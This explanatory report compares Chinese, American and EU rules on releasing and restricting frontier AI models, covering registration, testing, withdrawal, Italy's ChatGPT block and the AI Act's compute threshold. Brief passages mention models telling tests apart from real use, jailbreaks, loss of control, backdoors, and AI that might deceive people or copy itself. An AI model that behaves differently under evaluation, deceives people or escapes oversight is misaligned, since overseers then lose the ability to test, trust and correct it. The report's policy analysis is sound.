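# Government restrictions on domestic access to frontier AI models in China, the United States and the European Union

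## How a model reaches the public and where a government can step in

Since 2023 the governments of China, the United States and the European Union have been deciding whether, when and to whom developers may release their most capable AI models. Some of the rules apply to foreigners, but many apply to a government's own citizens and companies. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the models that qualify change quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best privately held models are less than a year ahead of the best freely downloadable ones.

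### Three routes to the user

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the model's output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are computer files, and anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. The ways of releasing a model to the public differ mainly in who has those files.

In a gated release, only users approved by the developer or a government may use the model. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Roughly 50 organisations got access first, so that they could repair their own code before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company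 was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Organisations admitted this way are often called trusted partners.

Most people use frontier models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can record and filter those requests, change the filters quickly, and close accounts. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak gets a model to do what these safeguards exist to prevent, and Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach for any developer at present. The company tries instead to keep jailbreaks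 narrow or expensive to find, and to watch for the ones that succeed.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set such models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more deeply, users can run them on their own machines, the developer cannot take access back, and the developer cannot see what users do. A hospital can therefore use an open model without sending patient records to anyone. A criminal can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

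Releases don't always fit neatly into these three routes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code. A developer may also move from one route to another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the dates for several cases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, while the Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Even after a model is published, many people can't run it on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, individual weights). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people must rent machines to run the full model or wait for a smaller derivative.

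Researchers have debated these choices for years, mostly treating them as the developer's to make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Solaiman with the idea of a gradient of release and Shevlane with "structured access", in which a developer keeps the power to monitor use and revoke access. Seger and colleagues went further and advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. A government that wants a say has to take part of the decision away from the developer, or at least attach conditions to it.

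### What a state can do

The measures below are listed roughly from mild to strict, though a voluntary test may burden a company less than a demanding reporting requirement.

1. Reporting. The developer must tell an authority what it has built, what risks it has found and what it has done about them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models works largely in this way: developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks and report on both, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes.
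2. Pre-release testing. Officials or outside experts examine the model for dangerous abilities before it becomes available. An American executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary version, in which the government gets access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do.
3. Registration. A public AI service must complete a filing with the authorities before launch, as in China.
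4. Gated release at the state's wish. The government helps to choose the first users. The June order provides for this too, again on a voluntary basis. Later that month an American developer confined its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
5. Licensing. Release is unlawful until an authority gives permission. The June order contains a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence of this kind.
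6. Withdrawal. The state has a model taken off the market after release. Under the EU AI Act, in *Article 93*, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
7. Blocking. The state tells network operators, app stores or hosting sites to stop carrying a service. This needs no cooperation from the developer, which makes it the usual last resort against a foreign company that ignores orders.

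Registration and licensing can be hard to tell apart. If a service may not start until an authority accepts the developer's filing, and the authority may refuse the filing or leave it unanswered, the developer is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence.

### One model released three ways

Suppose a developer gives 50 firms access to a new model, sells access through an API, or publishes the weights, and a week later the government concludes that the model is dangerous. The table shows what each measure can still achieve in each case, assuming the 50 firms use the model on the developer's computers and have no copy of the weights.

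| Measure taken a week after release | Given to 50 firms | Sold through an API | Posted as open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Full effect: the developer knows every user | Full effect: the developer has usage records | Weak: the developer can report its own tests but sees little of the use |
| Testing | Full effect: results can change safeguards or access | Full effect: one fix reaches all users | Warns defenders; changes no existing copy |
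| Registration | Can become a condition of a wider launch | Can become a condition of continued service | Reaches companies that offer the model as a public service, not private users |
| Gated release | Already in place; the list can shrink | The developer can close general access and keep approved customers | None |
| Licensing | Can stop a wider release | Can stop the service until a licence arrives | Can stop the next model, not this one |
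| Withdrawal | Works within hours | Works within hours | Ends the official download; copies remain |
| Blocking | Seldom needed | Cuts off most users in the country | Makes copies harder to find |

The first two columns are nearly the same because in both cases the model has never left the developer's machines. The developer can also restore access after withdrawing it. When a US order applied to two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off within a day, and about two weeks later one of them was available worldwide again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

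Open weights differ because every download is a complete working copy that runs without further contact with the developer. The developer cannot shut that copy down or force its user to install an update. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their own copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted, and Kapoor and colleagues add that users can pass the files directly to one another. No provider of open weights could therefore fully carry out a "recall" under the EU's Article 93.

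Switching off a hosted model after a week does not remove what customers have already made with it. A customer who used the model to write attack software on the Wednesday would still have that software after the shutdown on the Monday. Thieves could also steal closed weights, which would turn a gated release into an unplanned open one with even fewer protections. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

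A government has nearly all of its influence over an open-weight model before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown a model to be and on the context of its use. Someone has to judge the danger in advance, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

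### Four dangers

Governments restrict models for different reasons, and a measure that suits one reason may be useless for another.

One worry is that a model may produce false, manipulative or illegal material, or political statements that a government does not tolerate. China's registration system deals mainly with this. The EU covers it more narrowly, through a Code of Practice that requires developers to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Because such material reaches the public mainly through popular apps, a state can limit much of it by regulating those services, without restricting the model weights.

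Another danger is what people can do with the model, above all break into computer systems or build weapons. The EU's list includes both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The American order of June 2026 covers only cyber abilities, and a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when it passes a classified threshold on them. The route of release matters most for this danger, because a handful of capable misusers can cause serious harm, and they are the people most likely to strip the safeguards from an open model.

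Governments also cite loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) find the concept in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and the EU's Code of Practice. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report growing concern about it in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body, along with concern about abuse of open models. Limits on public access are poorly suited to this danger because a model could get out of control inside the company that built it, before any customer has access. Testing and reporting during development seem more relevant than a list of approved users.

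Dependence on a foreign supplier creates a different danger, that of losing access to a model that may work perfectly well. European politicians had feared an American "kill switch" for some time, and *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the US order of June 2026 seemed to confirm that it existed. This fear conflicts with the fear of misuse, because open weights are the only form of AI that a foreign government cannot switch off and also the hardest to police.

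### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. Releasing a model that can help with an attack does not necessarily make attacks more likely, because people may already be able to get the same help elsewhere.

In an invented example, 1,000 criminals try to break into hospital networks in a given year, and 20 succeed with the tools already available. A developer then publishes a new model's weights, and the next year, with all else equal, 23 succeed. The marginal risk is the 3 additional break-ins. If the developer had instead sold the same model through an API and 22 had succeeded, publishing the weights would account for only 1 of those 3. If hospitals used the model to repair their own software, so that only 18 attacks succeeded, the marginal risk would be negative.

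How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline, which changes as new models come out. Suppose that each new release adds 5 percent to the previous year's total. No single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the 20 break-ins have become almost 33. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection, that acceptable increases can compound into a large total. The choice of baseline also matters for real models. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and that leading Chinese open models did about as well. The release therefore added little to what those Chinese models already offered, but it would have added more if no one had published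 such a model.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step method. Analysts name the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show the added risk, judge how easily society can defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. When they applied the method themselves, they found that open image models had clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people. But they judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because they knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model.

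That second judgement dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption is safe after Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns against measuring risk only on release day, since later users can retrain an open model and weaken its protections. Kapoor and colleagues say their method does not weigh risks against benefits, so even a sound estimate would not settle whether to release a model.

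### A country's own public and foreigners

Formally, separate laws limit access for a country's own public and for foreigners. Rules on registration, licensing and market withdrawal determine what a company may offer inside the country, while export controls restrict what may leave it, usually to keep technology from a rival's military or intelligence services.

American export controls can also restrict access inside the United States, through the rule on deemed exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, explains in *What is a deemed export?* that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Releasing it to a Canadian engineer in California, for example, can count as an export to Canada. When the rule is applied to an online model, the developer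 has to know the nationality of every user, including its American customers' foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Few online services collect that information. The order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said that it could not separate them from other users at short notice, so Americans lost access to the two models as well.

Time and identity checks could ease that problem for a hosted model. They would not help with open weights, since users in Ohio and Beijing can download a file from a public website on the same terms. A government can keep open weights from foreigners only by preventing their publication, which also keeps them from its own citizens.

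## China, 2023 to 2024: registration before a chatbot may serve the public

China's government wrote some of the world's earliest binding rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In July, the CAC and six other state bodies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Both versions required companies to go to the regulator before opening a chatbot to the public, but the final version covered fewer companies and had looser requirements.

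### From the April draft to the July text

The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China only |
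| Who must file | Every provider, before serving the public | Providers whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Sign a service agreement when they register |
| Banned output found after launch | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities; no deadline |
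| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) where other laws set no penalty | No fines of its own; other laws still apply |

Developers would have struggled most with the demand for "true and accurate" output. A language model composes likely sequences of words, some of which are false, and nobody knows how to prevent this entirely. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, thought the demand might be impossible for chatbots to meet.

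The new limit on scope mattered even more. DigiChina's translators read the draft as covering research and development even when no service was offered to the public. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering developers only if they serve the public, and the draft had no exemption to settle the point. Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI, as long as they don't offer it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and a bank can give its staff an AI assistant, without filing anything under these rules.

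The Measures give no reason for this exemption, but two are easy to infer. The first is that a tool used only inside a laboratory or a bank has no mass audience, and the list of banned content in Article 4 starts with incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. The second is that the government wanted the industry to grow. The final text added passages encouraging shared computing resources and public platforms for training data.

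Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and to "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. Development here means technical and economic progress. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and Article 4 shows that the drafters meant it to cover concerns from separatism to users' privacy. Article 3 gives officials no rule for resolving conflicts between the two aims. The Measures mostly avoid such conflicts by exempting work inside companies and laboratories and applying the controls when a service launches to the public.

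Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that the rules help the industry by conveying information and enabling coordination, while offering the Chinese public little protection. The changes since the April draft fit that reading, but companies' experience of trying to launch chatbots fits it less well.

### How a company registers

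A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The requirement depends on the service's influence, not the model's abilities, so a company must file for a mediocre chatbot with a large audience but not for a far more capable model that it uses only internally.

The wording comes from an older register, which the CAC opened in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Companies had ten working days after launch to register, so the requirement could hardly stop a launch. For generative AI, the CAC kept the wording but added a separate, much more demanding procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, reconstructs this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The rough outline below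 adds the rules in force in late 2026 to that account.

1. The company works out which track applies. A developer with its own model needs a national filing with the CAC. A company whose app merely calls a model that someone else has already filed registers with the local cyberspace office instead. Firms that add a chatbot to customer service or marketing often underestimate this question, according to the lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?").
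2. The developer enters its algorithm in the older register, which is largely a formality.
3. It assesses its own model and hands in a security report, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office, so that officials can question the model before the public does. If they don't like the answers, the developer retrains the model and they try again.
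5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the service appears on a public list. The operator must then show users the name of the model and its filing number.

The lawyers disagreed about who runs the tests. Some told Bit Wise that provincial offices do, others said the offices only forward paperwork to Beijing, and several said the CAC had hired outside testers. All described a procedure that kept changing.

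Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to a licence. Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which made registration work like licensing. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since a company can't launch until officials are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. How often officials hold a model back is unknown, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and a company never formally fails, though it may have to keep retraining and retesting its model for a long time. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had registered. The rest were not necessarily held back, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that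 may never have planned a public launch.

A provider that skips registration risks a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault. If it refuses to comply, or if the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service, and other laws may add penalties. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. It does not break that number down by offence, so the share that were unregistered is unclear.

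### What the model has to pass

In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It explains how a developer should show that a model is safe enough, which the Measures do not. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to breaches of privacy, and developers must write questions that cover them.

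| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest permitted samples, a chatbot may give up to 100 bad answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The last rule prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything that sounds political. The permitted questions must include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on those subjects.

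A developer may not train a model on a source if more than 5 percent of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy". In a hand-checked sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, 96 percent must be clean. The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it should update every week.

Developers run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that hardly any had done so. Officials then run their own tests through the accounts described above, and provincial offices often want better scores than the standard requires. The technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to reach a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

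A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than legally binding, although a developer that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. The standard, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the same thresholds but moves the two refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods. It removes a check on the supply of chips and software and adds regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also adds a requirement that models running on a user's own device have a built-in content filter and keep safety logs.

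### How many services have registered

Registration has not kept the number of Chinese chatbots small. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) reports that 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, and its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the figure at 748 a year later. By 31 October 2026, the total had reached 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

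In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian studied more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. That total is much higher than the official one because Qian included the separate register of "deep synthesis" algorithms, in which a company may enter several functions of one product. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an earlier count of a similar kind, found 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, with about 2,000 companies offering generative AI to the public.

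Private companies filed most of the models in Qian's data. State-owned firms, universities and government bodies filed far fewer, usually tools for one field such as civil engineering or law. Five provinces accounted for more than 80 percent of the entries, which Qian links partly to local subsidies. Dozens of cities in those provinces pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Some companies may therefore choose where to file based on the subsidies, which makes the totals a poor measure of innovation. Local governments were also paying companies to complete a procedure that outsiders tend to see as a burden. That burden is mostly delay, as developers usually waited two to five months for acceptance.

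The register lists model families, and developers rarely file again for a new version. DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1, for example, share a single entry. Under the national standard, developers are supposed to reassess a model after an "important" update, but they do this in-house, and the standard does not define "important". Officials may therefore have examined a company's first chatbot closely but never formally tested a much more capable successor. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, which may partly make up for the lack of formal testing.

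### Why ChatGPT and Claude were never on offer

The Measures came into force almost nine months after ChatGPT appeared, so they can't be the original reason for its absence from China. OpenAI did not open the service to users in mainland China, and Anthropic has not included it in its list of supported regions. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that from 9 July it would block API traffic from unsupported places, including China.

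Chinese law would have kept both products out anyway. The Measures apply to any service for the mainland public, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 20, the CAC tells other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Under Article 23, foreign investors must also follow the investment laws and obtain any permits they require. To register ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to give officials test accounts and a list of blocked keywords, and to train the model until its answers on Chinese politics were acceptable.

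A Chinese company could not easily avoid the registration requirement by putting its own name on an American model. TC260-003 required anyone building on another firm's model to use one that had been filed. Lawyers disagreed about whether this ruled out Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, if a Chinese firm had retrained it enough for the new version to pass the tests. The 2025 standard no longer includes the clause. But an app that only forwards questions to ChatGPT still has no model filing number to display, and in 2026 the authorities acted against resellers of foreign models.

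Being American does not bar a company from registering. Qian found Tesla among the filers. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Censorship or safety?

Many critics see the whole system as censorship. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report covers the party-state's own use of AI rather than its requirements for launching a chatbot. But developers need keyword lists and automatic classifiers to register a chatbot, and censors can use the same tools.

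The objection looks too strong on a simple count of the 31 risks in the standard. Only 8 fall under "socialist core values", and these include terrorism and pornography. Another 9 concern discrimination, 7 concern individual rights, including privacy and health, 5 concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and 2 concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Some of the other rules would look familiar in Europe. For instance, companies must give users an easy way to keep their conversations from being used for training, and parents must be able to limit a child's use.

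The testing requirements give the most weight to political content, though. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for every other risk. The keyword list and the refusal tests need to cover only politics and discrimination, and a political risk needs twice as many keywords as a discrimination risk. The rules on other harms are also harder to enforce. Lawyers told Bit Wise that officials struggle to check where training data came from or whether it infringes copyright, whereas anyone with a test account can ask a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square protests. The Carnegie Endowment, writing while the Measures were still a draft, called information control a central goal of China's AI rules but pointed to their many other provisions. That still seems right as a description of the texts.

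The system is weakest on the dangers that dominate the American debate. TC260-003 had one sentence about them, which told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence. The 31 risks don't explicitly include them either, although a catch-all for other illegal content might cover some. The pass mark allows a 10 percent failure rate, which may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a model that gave usable help with a weapon in one attempt out of ten would be very dangerous. The standard also doesn't require testers to try jailbreaks, which a determined attacker would try first.

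Officials could add tougher tests to registration, because they already get access to a model before the public does. But the Measures have no separate rule for publishing open weights. A 2026 proposal would introduce tiered review for such releases.

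## The European Union, 2023 to 2025: from Italy's ChatGPT block to the AI Act

The first European restriction on a leading AI model came in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority stopped OpenAI from serving ChatGPT to people in Italy. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law written before chatbots were popular. The EU's AI Act, which deals with the models themselves, became law in 2024. Under the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can have a model taken off the market, but developers don't need permission to release one.

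### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. Only two weeks before the order, OpenAI had given paying subscribers GPT-4, then the most capable model on sale, so the order cut off the Italian public's access to a frontier model.

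What GPT-4 might help a criminal to do played no part in the decision. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list the Garante's four findings:

1. OpenAI did not inform people that it was collecting and using their data.
2. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
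4. OpenAI's own terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company had no way of checking users' ages.

The GDPR lets a regulator limit the "processing" of personal data, which includes almost anything a company does with information about a person. OpenAI could hardly run accounts and store conversations for Italians without processing their data, so the order was effectively a ban on the service in Italy. The order applied as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the government, according to The Decoder (2023).

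The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block lifted. It had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and ask users their age. The other two conditions were to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

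The accuracy condition was milder than the requirement for "true and accurate" output that China's regulator proposed in the same month. OpenAI had to offer people a way to correct false information about themselves or, where correction was technically impossible, to have their data erased. None of the nine conditions required the company to retrain the model or test it for dangerous abilities.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes a page OpenAI had published by then, for users and non-users, about its use of personal data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also added an online objection form and a fuller privacy policy, and that it applied its changes across Europe. One national regulator had therefore changed the service there in four weeks. The changes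 made the product more transparent but did little to keep children out, because the new age check relied on the age users typed in.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It announced the decision that December. It faulted the company for failing to report the March 2023 data breach, training on personal data without an identified legal basis, providing poor privacy notices, lacking age checks and not carrying out the earlier campaign.

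On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act against it. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

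The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante did not make one until nine months after Ireland took over.

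The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections (PPC Land, 2026), so it never decided whether training ChatGPT had broken privacy law. The annulled fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The judgment did not overturn the March 2023 block, which the Garante imposed before OpenAI had a recognised European base. But a national regulator would find it harder to impose a similar block on a company with an office in Dublin. The GDPR still allows urgent national measures in such cases, usually for no more than three months. Companies without a European base remain more exposed, and the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 (Chiara, 2025).

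### Three governments against the Parliament

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft assigned AI systems a risk level based on their use. A program that ranked job applicants, for example, was high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements, while chatbots were low-risk. Il Foglio (2023) describes how ChatGPT then split both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Some politicians feared that chatbots could manipulate people and wanted to treat them like high-risk systems, while others preferred lighter rules.

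In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before release and enter their models in an EU database. Supporters argued that only the original developer could test a model properly or repair it. If the law applied only to uses, a small firm that built a tutoring app on GPT-4 would be responsible for faults it could not see or fix.

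France, Germany and Italy rejected this approach in a joint paper that Reuters reported in November 2023. They argued that the risk lay in how people used AI, and that the law should not regulate the technology itself. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limitations. The governments also had an industrial interest, because France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were among the few European companies trying to compete with OpenAI.

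The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 imposed binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models and additional ones on developers of the most powerful, which was closer to the Parliament's position. It kept part of the three governments' proposal by allowing companies to use codes of practice to show compliance. The threshold for the stricter duties was also high enough to exclude the models Mistral had published by then. French President Emmanuel Macron still complained within days that Europe was regulating technology it would no longer invent.

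### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act reserves its stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that can spread widely through the products companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that helped thousands of people attack hospital networks would probably qualify, unlike a flaw in one hospital's scheduling software.

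High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

Developers can estimate this number before training starts. A language model reads text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. For every piece, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. The usual estimate is therefore:

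training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for that model. The table applies the formula to four invented models, each trained on 15 trillion pieces.

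| Parameters | Estimated operations | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 | Just below the Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model |
| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | General-purpose, just below the systemic-risk line |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| 400 billion, of which 40 billion work on each piece | 3.6 × 10^24 | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk line |

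The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the guide figure at 10^23 training operations for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible both above and below that figure. A chess program, for example, stays outside the rules however much computing power its training took, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

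The last row of the table shows a weakness of the threshold. Many modern models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, so training a model of a given size takes much less computing power. The count also excludes the computing power a model uses while answering, although extra time to reason can greatly improve its answers. As developers learn to train good models with fewer operations, more of those models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but prefers it because companies can easily calculate it.

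Article 51 lets the Commission correct for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it is an exception, but the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the argument fails, the developer may still sell the model.

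### What developers must do

All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition of the Act. They must keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

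*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

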